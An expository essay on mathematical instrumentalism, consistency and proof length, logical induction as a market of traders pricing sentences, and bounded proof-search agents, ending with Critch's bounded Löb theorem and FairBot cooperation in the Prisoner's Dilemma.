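An instrumentalist uses a theory to derive results of a certain kind and does not need its axioms to be true. Hilbert compared statements about the infinite, which he called ideal, with the square root of −1, which simplifies the theory of equations. He thought that the purpose of such methods was brevity and economy of thought, and that in mathematics "success is the supreme court to whose decisions everyone submits". But however successful the ideal statements were, he also required a finitary proof that they lead to no contradiction. Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof for the theories Hilbert had in mind.

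Michael Detlefsen has defended a version of instrumentalism in which only useful ideal proofs need a guarantee. As Zach explains it, an ideal proof is useful only if it is simpler than any finitary proof of the same result and short enough for a person to understand.

If the useful proofs in an ideal theory S all have at most n symbols, it is enough to know Con_S(n), the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Con_S(n) has a finitary proof, because one can check every string of that length or less. The difficulty is the length of such a proof. Even S has no proof of Con_S(n) shorter than some fixed power of n, and logicians expect finitary proofs to be much longer.

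Detlefsen also considered changing what counts as a proof. Under a definition that goes back to Rosser, a derivation of A is a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code ends in ¬A. PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense. Paseau objects in *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel’s theorem, and inductive evidence* that the definition only prevents one theorem from being the negation of another, and that several theorems together might still imply a contradiction. The definition also undermines the advantage of short proofs, because anyone who doesn't already trust the theory to be consistent must check every string with a smaller code to be sure that a derivation counts.

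If the instrument must also be conservative over finitary mathematics, it proves no new finitary results, so its only value is in making proofs shorter or easier to find. The evidence on length is mixed. Caldon and Ignjatović show that the induction axioms of IΣ₁ greatly shorten some finitary proofs, but that adding weak König's lemma saves at most a polynomial more. *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (2020) proves the same polynomial bound for weak König's lemma combined with Ramsey's theorem for pairs. That theorem states that if we give each pair of whole numbers one of two colours, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in the same colour. The 2020 bound applies to sentences that begin with "for all" and have up to three alternating blocks of quantifiers.

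*A non-speedup result for the chain-antichain principle over a weak base theory* (2025) observes that when a stronger theory proves no new sentences of a given kind, its speed-up on those sentences is usually either at most polynomial or greater than any fixed number of iterated exponentials.

Ignjatović's thesis, *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs*, uses results like these to argue that some forms of instrumentalism are untenable. They do count against the claim that infinite sets are valuable because they greatly shorten finitary proofs, at least for someone who already accepts IΣ₁. But a polynomial saving, such as from 10^12 symbols to 10^6, could still bring a proof within a reasoner's budget. Length also doesn't measure how hard a proof is to find. Detlefsen asked whether proof theory had any measure of that difficulty in a 1999 message to a logicians'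 mailing list, *Hilbert's Program and complexity*, and a reply said that no precise one seemed to be available.

Paseau's own defence of instrumentalism drops the demand for a consistency proof and requires only high confidence that the theory is consistent, which other evidence can supply. For ZF with choice, mathematicians have searched for a contradiction for about a century without finding one. They also have a clear picture of sets built up in stages, which the axioms seem to describe. At a conference in 2006, the set theorist Hugh Woodin promised to resign his chair in favour of the first person to find a contradiction in a much stronger theory.

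This evidence is weaker because people have examined only fairly short proofs. The contradictions in early set theory took only a line or two to derive, which suggests that others would also show up quickly. But Paseau mentions a plausible-looking large cardinal axiom that Kenneth Kunen proved inconsistent with a non-obvious argument.

An undiscovered long contradiction in S would matter less to a reasoner who can carry out only short calculations. If S has a short proof of a false universal sentence, verifying a counterexample takes nearly as many symbols as the shortest contradiction in S. When that is far more than the reasoner can write out, no calculation within the reasoner's reach would conflict with the sentence, even though it is false.

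Paseau also points out that the length of a proof can be a reason to doubt it. Suppose each line of a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, independently of the others. A 10,000-line proof then has only about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. If a ten-line proof uses an axiom in which we have 99% confidence, the chance that the axiom is true and the proof contains no mistakes is nearly 99%.

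Paseau gives a real example of an extra assumption shortening a proof. Church's thesis says that a program can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a fixed procedure. The theorem that a single program can simulate all others has a one-line proof from this thesis, while a textbook proof without it takes about five pages. According to Paseau, mathematicians who have seen both proofs trust the short one more, although the thesis itself rests on evidence rather than proof. In this case, brevity is a reason to use the additional assumption, but only for someone who is already confident of it.

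### What accepting a theory commits one to

The usefulness of Con(T) may be irrelevant to whether we should accept it, if accepting T already entitles us to believe Con(T). The logician Solomon Feferman held that anyone who accepts a theory ought to accept, on the same grounds, principles stating that what the theory proves is true. Walter Dean objects that there seems to be nothing wrong with accepting only PA.

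Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean but defends a weaker claim: someone who knows the axioms of PA can come to know Con(PA) without giving a justification for it. He describes three stages:

- **Noticing what one accepts.** A mathematician who has been using PA realises that she believes its basic axioms and would accept any instance of induction, whatever the formula. She concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
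- **Noticing what one relies on.** She realises that a contradiction in PA would destroy her commitment to it. It would be irrational to remain fully certain of the axioms while treating a contradiction as a real possibility. She must either accept PA less firmly or believe that it is consistent.
- **Translating into arithmetic.** She codes proofs as numbers and checks that the arithmetical formula for provability matches provability in PA. Her belief then becomes a belief in the sentence Con(PA).

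The inductive arguments in the first and third stages use additional vocabulary, but Horsten says they belong to theories that prove no new arithmetical sentences, so they do not contain a hidden proof of Con(PA). The reasoner acquires the new belief at the second stage, when she keeps her full acceptance of PA. Horsten says she is entitled to this belief, meaning that it is warranted without a supporting argument.

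The philosopher Crispin Wright, whose work Horsten builds on, would allow a reasoner only to trust that PA is consistent, not to believe it. Wright worries that it is circular to argue from the results of an inquiry to what the inquiry presupposes. Horsten replies that the reasoner is making explicit what she was relying on, and taking a risk in continuing to rely on it, rather than deriving consistency from the theorems of PA.

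Cezary Cieśliński suggested another example, which shows a limit of reflection. Someone who believes whatever a guru teaches, only because he assumes the guru is holy, may reflect in the same way and conclude that the guru is reliable. He is not entitled to that conclusion, because he had no justification for his original beliefs. The warrant for Con(PA) likewise depends on a justification for the axioms of PA. On Horsten's account, the mathematician has an entitlement to Con(PA) but not a justification for it, so it is unclear whether she can repeat the process to reach Con(PA + Con(PA)).

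Unlike speed-up, reflection separates Con(PA) from ¬Con(PA). Nobody can coherently be certain of both the axioms of PA and ¬Con(PA), which says that those axioms lead to a contradiction. An instrumentalist could still use PA + ¬Con(PA) to derive universal sentences, but there would be little point.

Horsten allows that a mathematician might respond differently with set theory. When she realises that she relies on its consistency, she might accept it only provisionally and carry on as before until a contradiction appears. According to *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, the commitments of this weaker, instrumental kind of acceptance have been studied less.

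The difference between these views matters when a reasoner finds a short proof about a particular program. Suppose the reasoner accepts ZF with choice, adds a large cardinal axiom, and proves that the program never halts. This is a universal sentence, so the reasoner can accept it if it is confident that the enlarged theory is consistent. If the proof instead shows that the program halts, consistency is not enough, and an instrumentalist can only run the program to find out. Reflecting on ZF with choice does not help either, because it supports the consistency of that theory, not the existence of large cardinals. To accept that the program halts without running it, the reasoner needs evidence that the axiom is true, or at least that the enlarged theory proves no false existence claims.

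## Assigning probabilities to sentences before they are proved

A reasoner can have good grounds for estimating the probability of a sentence without having a proof of it or trusting an axiom that would supply one. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody can compute this digit, but most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. Similarly, before testing a large number N for divisors, one might estimate its probability of being prime as about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a 100-digit number.

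These estimates express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts, caused by limited computation rather than missing evidence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast two reasons for not knowing what a computer will print. We may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see, in which case more thinking won't help. Or we may know that the program determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but not have had time to work out the answer.

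### Logical omniscience

The laws of probability cannot describe someone who knows how to do a calculation but is unsure of its result. These laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Take the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is 7". If it is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of it too. If it is false, they must give it probability 0. Only someone who knows the digit can obey these laws. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and I. J. Good had recognised it by 1950.

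An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent over T if it gives every theorem of T probability 1, gives equivalent sentences the same probability, and always satisfies

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that such an assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the models of T, the structures in which all of T's axioms hold. As Yuan explains, a theorem holds in every model, so its probability is 1 however long its proof is. An undecided sentence such as Con(PA) holds in some models of PA and fails in others, so its probability can lie between 0 and 1. A coherent reasoner therefore knows every theorem of T and is unsure only about sentences that T leaves undecided.

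No algorithm can compute coherent probabilities for a consistent theory T that contains Q, for much the same reason that none can decide what T proves. Suppose an algorithm computed them as fractions. We could then go through all sentences in order, each time adding the sentence or its negation to T, whichever was more probable together with our earlier choices. The combined choices would always have positive probability, so they would never contradict T. We would then have an algorithm that extends T to a consistent theory settling every sentence, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

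Speed-up undermines one defence of omniscience as a harmless idealisation, namely that a person could eventually prove any theorem simple enough to matter. The sentence δ(googolplex), which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in PA of at most a googolplex of symbols", has a short description. It is a theorem of PA, so a coherent reasoner over PA must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but nobody will ever prove it in PA. We also cannot say how long a proof we would have to allow for the idealisation to be justified, because no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

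Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is too strict for logical facts. Someone who gives even odds on whether a distant digit of π is even will lose to any bookmaker who has computed the digit. The bettor loses because the bookmaker had more computing time, which does not make the odds unreasonable.

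### Coherence with the deductions one has made

A natural remedy is to apply the laws of probability only to known implications. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person should be required to make B at least as probable as A only after she has worked out that A implies B. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman tied coherence to the deductions that a person can make. On either view, we can give each possible value of a digit of π a probability of 1/10 until we compute the digit.

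These proposals also account for changes of mind that come from thinking alone. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. The person already knew that area but had not noticed that the formula gives it. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway is 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is right rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. A coherent reasoner could learn nothing from the friend, since it would have known from the start what the formula gives when the height is zero.

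Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the laws of probability until someone has proved an implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. A person who gives a probability of 99% to the 10^100th digit's being 9 breaks no rule that she can apply. Neither does someone who has watched a program print 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first million inputs and gives a probability of 1% to its doing so on the next.

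### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues supply a standard by treating probabilities as prices in a market. P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. At a price of 0.7, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 70 cents each. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow program called the deductive process lists theorems of T. We can suppose that by day n it has listed every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

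A trader is a program that takes time polynomial in n to produce its rule for buying and selling on day n. The rule may depend on the prices up to and including that day's. Suppose the prices of "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and Goldbach's conjecture are 90, 5 and 98 cents. A trader that can do some arithmetic and values the conjecture below its price might buy four shares in the first sentence, sell three in the second and sell one in the third, for a net cost of $2.47.

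We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day t, the trader never risks more than t/2 dollars, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

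A trader can also profit from sentences that T leaves undecided. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader gains without learning which sentence is true.

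A market with computable prices is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it, meaning that no efficient strategy with limited risk can keep winning for ever. This condition is weaker than forbidding Dutch books, because a bookmaker who happens to know one digit of π may still win a bet on it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every theory T. The main difficulty is that the trades depend on the day's prices, but those prices must be chosen with the trades in view. Consider a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy χ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would stop the trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the trading rules to vary continuously with the prices, so that a trader who would buy at one price and sell at a higher one does neither at some price in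 between.

For many sentences at once, the argument uses Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a cube to itself has a fixed point. Take the function that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, lowers it by the number it would sell, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. An algorithm can search for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 in total.

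To handle every trader instead of just one, the algorithm combines them all into a single trader. The kth trader appears in many versions with different budgets, and the algorithm multiplies the trades of the version with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b). If any trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, but the algorithm sets the prices so that the combined trader gains less than $1.

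The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could profit forever by buying it when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. The limits are coherent over T in the sense defined above. This is consistent with the argument that no algorithm computes coherent probabilities, because no algorithm can compute how close a price is to its limit.

### High prices for theorems without known proofs

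Giving theorems probability 1 in the limit is easy. An algorithm can price every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof and at 1 afterwards. A logical inductor does better, by a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. Suppose a program lists theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … of T and takes a time polynomial in n to write down φ_n. Then

P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows,

however long the proofs are.

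Suppose instead that P_n(φ_n) were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share in φ_n on the first such day and wait until the deductive process listed φ_n. The share would then be worth $1 under every remaining assignment, a gain of at least 10 cents. The trader would then look for the next theorem priced below 90 cents and repeat the process. It would never hold more than one share in a sentence still awaiting proof, so it would never risk more than $1, and its gains would have no limit. That would exploit the market. (To make the rule continuous, the trader buys a fraction of a share when the price is near the threshold.)

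A trader can exploit the market even if it waits an enormous time between purchases, because exploitation has no time limit. The theorem therefore applies even to sentences designed to have long proofs. Let f(n) be 2^(2^n), and let δ_f(n) again be the sentence "I have no proof in PA of at most f(n) symbols". PA proves each of these sentences, and a program can write them down quickly, so the price of δ_f(n) on day n in a logical inductor over PA tends to 1. The deductive process cannot list δ_f(n) until after day f(n), and f(20) has more than 315,000 digits.

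A program that can efficiently list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … can also list every second sentence, or only φ_1, φ_4, φ_9 and so on. The theorem applies to these lists too, so the inductor learns to assign the listed theorems probabilities near 1 at a rate of two a day, or at any polynomial rate, rather than only one a day. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the lowest probability assigned to φ_n from day n onwards tends to 1 as n grows.

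"Logical Induction" compares the inductor to G. H. Hardy reading the work of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced mathematical claims without rigorous proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust later claims that he had not yet proved. Similarly, suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory T cannot prove this in general. T can still prove it for each particular input, because a proof can trace the program's run. As n grows, the probability that the inductor assigns by day n to the claim about the nth input approaches 1, even if that run takes far longer than n days.

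When a list mixes truths and falsehoods in no discernible pattern, the prices approach the frequency of truths. Let A(n) be a very fast-growing function, and consider the sentences "the A(n)th digit of π is 7". Suppose that one in ten is true, and that the same frequency holds in every infinite subsequence an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses the market's prices. This is plausible but unproved. Then the price on day n tends to 0.1. Each sentence's price later moves to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches the digit. On day n, the prices of the ten possible values of the A(n)th digit add up to nearly 1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all ten together. An inductor could not keep giving 99% to the digit 9, which Hacking's rule would allow.

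Much of a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture comes from analogy, as Corfield stressed in the comments on Yuan's post. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that it could if a program can write down the two sides of the analogy. If φ_n and ψ_n are hard to settle but usually agree, their prices on day n come to agree, except where the inductor has a better way to predict one of them. Shulman doubted that many real analogies match sentences one to one like this.

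### Consistency, with and without a limit on proof length

The bounded consistency statements are an example of theorems that are easy to list but hard to prove. For a consistent theory T and any computable function f, Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor over T satisfies

P_n(Con_T(f(n))) tends to 1.

The inductor's price for Con_T(f(n)) on day n approaches 1 by provability induction, because T proves each Con_T(f(n)) by checking strings. A reasoner that relied on proofs in PA would need a proof at least as long as some fixed power of f(n) to confirm Con_PA(f(n)), but the inductor's price approaches 1 without one.

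The same holds for other theories, including stronger ones. If ZF is consistent, then PA also proves, by checking every string of at most f(n) symbols, that none of them is a ZF proof of a contradiction. So the probability that a logical inductor over PA assigns to Con_ZF(f(n)) on day n tends to 1. Pudlák's conjecture implies that PA has no proofs of the sentences Con_ZF(n) whose length is polynomial in n, but provability induction requires only that proofs exist.

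Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two theorems are unimpressive alone, since an algorithm could satisfy them by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. A logical inductor does better than this naive algorithm on inconsistent theories. Suppose a program efficiently lists inconsistent theories U_1, U_2, U_3, …, whose shortest contradictions get longer very quickly. The naive algorithm treats each theory as consistent until it finds the contradiction, whereas the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "U_n is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, because each of these sentences is a theorem.

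The price that a logical inductor over PA assigns to the unlimited statement Con(PA), or to any other sentence that PA leaves undecided, does not tend to 0 or 1. If it tended to 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on, spending at most $1 in all. PA's theorems never rule out the sentence being true, and if it were true, the total value of the trader's shares would grow without limit. A similar argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that the price cannot tend to 1.

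The probability of an undecided sentence settles at least C · 2^(−k) away from both 0 and 1, where C is a constant and k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. For a long and complicated axiom, k is large, so this bound guarantees very little.

The inductor therefore comes to assign each Con_PA(f(n)) a probability near 1, while its probability for Con(PA) converges to a lower value. Gaifman thought in 1964 that a reasoner's confidence in a universal sentence should approach certainty as it sees more and more of the instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no method can do this for every universal sentence if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities and their limits are coherent.

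Someone who accepts Con(PA) on other grounds, such as by reflecting on what she relies on when she uses PA, can still use the inductor. For each sentence φ, she divides the inductor's probability for "φ and Con(PA)" by its probability for Con(PA). These conditional probabilities form a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA).

Uncertainty about Con(PA) can also affect what an inductor predicts about its own prices. For any later day that it has enough time to name, a logical inductor's current price for φ_n comes to match the price it expects on that day. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, shows that this can fail for the limiting price. The example is a logical inductor over PA with an added instruction to set all prices to 0 permanently if PA ever turns out to contain a contradiction. PA is consistent, so the instruction never takes effect, and the price of 0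 = 0 tends to 1. PA proves that the limiting price of this sentence is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. So the inductor's expectation of the limiting price approaches its probability for Con(PA), which is less than 1. Garrabrant asked whether some inductor over PA avoids this mismatch. One reader proposed a construction, but then found a mistake in the proof that it worked.

### Learning to trust proofs in ZF

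A logical inductor never assigns certainty to an undecided axiom, even in the limit, but its probabilities for theorems derived from that axiom may converge to 1. An example is an inductor over PA that assigns probabilities to the bounded sentences ZF proves. The bounds can include powers, so a short sentence can mention a googolplex. If ZF is consistent, all these sentences are true, and PA proves each of them by a finite check that may be very long.

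Let φ_n be the output of a program that, given n, checks strings in order of length for proofs in ZF of bounded sentences. The program stops after n steps and prints the last bounded sentence for which it found a proof, or 0 = 0 if it found none.

The program takes about n steps to produce φ_n, so the list is efficient. If ZF is consistent, every sentence on the list is a theorem of PA, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 by provability induction. The inductor comes to assign high probability to whichever bounded sentence the search has just proved in ZF, although it is an inductor over PA and its deductive process never uses the axioms of ZF.

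With an alphabet of k signs, the program has to check about k^m strings to reach a ZF proof of m symbols, so the proved sentence joins the list on a day exponential in m. The proof in PA may take far longer to appear. For example, because ZF proves Con(PA), it has a proof of PA's sentence δ(N), where N is 2^(2^(2^n)), with only on the order of log n symbols. The search reaches that proof by a day polynomial in n, but the deductive process for PA does not list the sentence until after day N.

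For example, suppose the ZF proof of δ(googolplex) has a million symbols, written in an alphabet of twenty. The search finds the proof after checking about 10^1,301,030 strings. Each check takes many steps, but this adds little to the exponent. The deductive process for PA does not list δ(googolplex) until after day 10^(10^100).

Much of the delay comes from the crude search. If another program can efficiently write down ZF proofs of bounded sentences, one for each n, then the sentences can also be listed efficiently. By provability induction, the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n is near 1 once n is large enough.

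The restriction to bounded sentences excludes the law that x + y = y + x for all x and y, but it still allows the claims needed to apply that law. Anyone who applies it does so to two particular numbers, and the claim about those numbers is bounded. If ZF proves a universal sentence that PA leaves undecided, the inductor never becomes certain of the universal sentence, but it can become nearly certain of the instances.

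This result gives someone who accepts only PA a reason to care about proofs in ZF. It assumes that ZF is consistent, which such a person may doubt, but the inductor does not need this assumption to set its prices. It has no information about which theories are consistent, yet it eventually assigns high prices to the bounded theorems of every theory that is. If ZF is inconsistent, the search eventually finds proofs of false sentences, and the theorem no longer applies to the list. A trader could then profit by selling false sentences whenever their prices were high.

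Both points are sound, but they answer different questions. A person who accepts only PA can agree that if ZF is consistent, an inductor will learn to assign high probabilities to ZF's bounded theorems. She still needs some reason to think ZF is consistent before she can conclude that these probabilities will be high, or that a particular bounded theorem of ZF is true.

This kind of trust is also not evidence that the axioms are true. PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so its bounded theorems are true, and the inductor learns to trust them. It does not learn to trust the theory's unbounded existence claims, some of which are false.

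### How long the learning takes

Provability induction guarantees that for every margin ε there is some day N after which P_n(φ_n) stays above 1 − ε, but it does not give a value for N. N might be huge because, in the proof, the trader that corrects the prices buys one share and then waits for the deductive process, and the market may misprice any number of theorems in the meantime.

In the construction, the combined trader gains less than $1 and the scaled budgets of its parts add up to $2, so the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. At a profit of 10 cents a share, the limit would allow about 8 × 10^31 purchases, each followed by a wait for a proof. If the theorems are the sentences δ_f(n), each wait lasts more than f(n) days. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer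 traders can correct the prices sooner, but they don't show how much sooner.

For individual theorems, they prove that no computable bound exists. Suppose an algorithm could take any theorem φ and any margin ε and compute a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether T proves an arbitrary sentence φ by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day after the computed one on which the price was 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. This would make T decidable, which is impossible if T contains Q and is consistent.

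The same delay applies to trust in ZF. The search may first find a proof of a bounded sentence before the inductor has learned to trust the list. But the sentence appears on the list again and again, because we can lengthen any proof by adding irrelevant lines. For any ε, the inductor gives the sentence a probability above 1 − ε when it appears on a late enough day, but we cannot calculate which day is late enough.

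The criterion also puts no restriction on any finite stretch of prices. If we take a logical inductor and set every price to 0 on day 23, or on all of the first billion days, the result is still a logical inductor. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee that any price a person sees in her lifetime is reasonable. She would have to rely on further facts about the particular algorithm.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a series of observations. No algorithm can carry out this method exactly, but practical programs use a similar idea when they combine the forecasts of many simple predictors. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the same approach might work for logic, with a limited subject, a collection of fast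 traders and approximate methods for finding stable prices. In 2016 they left this question to experiment.

Their algorithm also has no way to select which calculations are worth the time, and users cannot focus it on a chosen question. For example, someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it towards sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture.

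## Agents that must act before a proof search ends

A logical inductor can keep revising its probabilities forever, but an agent that has to act must stop calculating at some point and use what it has found. In the simplest models, which leave out probabilities, the agent searches for proofs up to a fixed length about what its actions lead to, and then chooses.

### Choosing by proof search

The agent is a program A() that outputs an action, and the world is a program U() that outputs the agent's payoff, which depends on what A() returns. The agent has the code of both programs. It searches a theory T for proofs, at most N symbols long, of sentences such as "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". If it finds none, it takes a default action.

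Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 if PA has no proof of a contradiction in at most 2^1000 symbols, and 0 otherwise. Action 2 always gives a reward of 5. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a proof that action 1 gives 10. Otherwise it takes action 2.

PA is consistent, so an agent that takes action 1 receives 10. Whether the agent takes action 1 depends on T and N. If T is PA + Con(PA), the proof requires only U's code and the additional axiom, so a budget of a trillion symbols should be ample. If T is PA, a trillion symbols are not enough. Suppose the agent did find a proof. Then one could check that proof within PA, derive A() = 1 from the agent's code, and so derive U() = 10, which means that PA has no contradiction of at most 2^1000 symbols. If checking a proof of N symbols takes about N² symbols, this would prove Con_PA(2^1000) in about 10^24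 symbols. But the lower bound on the length of a PA proof of that sentence is about 10^295 symbols, up to an unknown constant. So the agent finds no proof and receives 5. With a budget larger than some fixed power of 2^1000, it would find a proof and receive 10.

The agent also can't find out in advance that it will take action 2. An observer can prove that it will by tracing the failed search to its end, but every such proof in PA is longer than about N symbols. If a shorter proof existed, "if A() = 1, then U() = 10" would follow from it immediately, because an implication with a false condition is true. The agent would find that proof and take action 1. PA could also prove that the agent takes action 1, and would then be inconsistent.

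The stronger theory helps here because its additional axiom is true. An inconsistent theory would also lead the agent to action 1, but it would do so regardless of the action's actual utility.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Such agents can also reason about proofs of their own actions. Here □p means that p has a proof in T, where T is a theory that contains PA. By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

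Suppose T proves □p → p. To show that T proves p, we use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → p. If T proves ψ, then it proves □ψ → p. It also proves □ψ, because the proof of ψ can be checked within T, and so it proves p. We can formalize this argument in T, so T proves □ψ → □p. Together with the assumption, this gives □ψ → p, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, so it also proves □ψ and hence p.

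An agent with a proof budget needs a version in which every proof has a stated maximum length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved one for formulas p(k) with a parameter k. Write □_m p for "p has a proof in T of at most m symbols". Suppose T proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number K such that T proves p(k) for every k greater than K, provided that f grows fast enough.

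The proof follows the same steps and keeps count of the symbols. This time ψ(k) is equivalent to "□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)", where g is a smaller limit than f. Let e(m) be the number of symbols T needs to confirm that a given proof of m symbols exists. If ψ(k) has a proof of g(k) symbols, we can build a proof of p(k) out of three parts: the proof of ψ(k), the confirmation that this proof exists, and a few steps that mention k. Its length is at most

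g(k) + e(g(k)) + C · log k.

The assumption about p(k) applies only if this total is at most f(k), so f must allow longer proofs than those mentioned in ψ(k). If f and g were the same function, the constructed proof would be too long for the assumption to apply, and the argument would fail.

Once the total fits, T proves □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k, so it proves ψ(k) for all large k by one general argument. Substituting a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with on the order of log k symbols. This is less than g(k) for large k, so T proves □_g(k) ψ(k), and p(k) follows.

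A suitable g exists if, for every constant C, f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of e(C · log k). This condition is mild when e is a polynomial. For example, let f(k) = k, g(k) = k^(1/3) and e(m) = m². When k is 10^21, ψ(k) is about proofs of up to 10^7 symbols, and confirming one takes about 10^14 symbols, far below the limit of 10^21. Critch expects e(m) to be only proportional to m for theorem provers designed to make checking easy. The theorem gives no value for K, which depends on the length of the general argument.

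### Programs that cooperate

Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. The first player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but it defects against a copy whose code has one extra comment.

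Critch's program FairBot_k searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted mutual defection or defended the right answer with an invalid argument.

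Both programs cooperate when k is large enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". By the program's code, T proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. This satisfies the assumption of the bounded theorem with f(k) = k, so T proves p(k) for all k above some K. The proof has on the order of log k symbols, so for large k both searches find a proof.

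The sentence δ(k) amounts to "I have no proof of at most k symbols", whereas the code makes p(k) equivalent to "p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols". Both sentences are true for large k, and an exhaustive search would establish either. But every proof of δ(k) in T is longer than k symbols, while p(k) has an exponentially shorter one. Each FairBot can therefore predict the other without tracing its search.

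If T is consistent, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot would need a proof in T that the opponent cooperates. That would be a false statement about the result of a finite calculation, and a consistent theory containing Q proves no such statement. But FairBot is not the best reply to every opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates and receives 2, when defecting would have earned it 3.

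Critch also proved that two different programs cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages, when their parameters are large enough and each provably cooperates on finding a proof that the other will. Each program must add an allowance to its search limit that grows with the length of its opponent's code, since a proof about a long program may have to be long. If e(m) is proportional to m, an allowance of 7ℓ² symbols for an opponent of ℓ characters satisfies the theorem's condition, which means seven million symbols for an opponent of 1,000 characters.

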